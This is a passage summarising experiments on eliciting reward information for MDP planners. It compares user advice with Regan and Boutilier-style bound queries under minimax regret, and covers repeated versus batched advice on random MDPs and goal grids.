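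They compared advice with bound queries on 50 random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, where the planner did not know the rewards of two thirds of the states. To choose the state for each piece of advice, they adapted both of Regan and Boutilier's rules. Bound queries were better at reducing maximum regret. Advice was better at reducing regret under the user's true reward function, which the experimenters knew but the planner did not.

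By the first measure, advice did worse than no advice. This could not happen if the policies exactly minimised maximum regret over the reward functions consistent with the advice, because adding constraints cannot raise minimax regret. The policies may have been suboptimal by this measure, for example because the solver stopped early or the calculation and evaluation used different starting states.

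Repeated interaction usually helped. On the random MDPs, fewer than ten pieces of action advice, each given in response to the planner's latest policy, worked better than an average of 17 given all at once. The advantage was greater on grids where an agent had to reach a goal. Naming the hoped-for outcome added almost nothing on these grids, because it was nearly always the next square on the way to the goal.

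In a third family of problems, the agent had to pass through one of several states with unknown rewards to reach the goal. Repeated advice did badly because both query rules rarely chose states off the agent's current route. Giving all the advice at once, with the hoped-for outcomes, worked very well.

A planner doesn't know the true reward function, so she cannot use regret under it to decide when to stop asking questions. The answers may already have led her to an excellent policy whose maximum regret is still high. If she needs a guarantee, she has to keep asking questions to rule out the remaining reward functions under which the policy would do badly.
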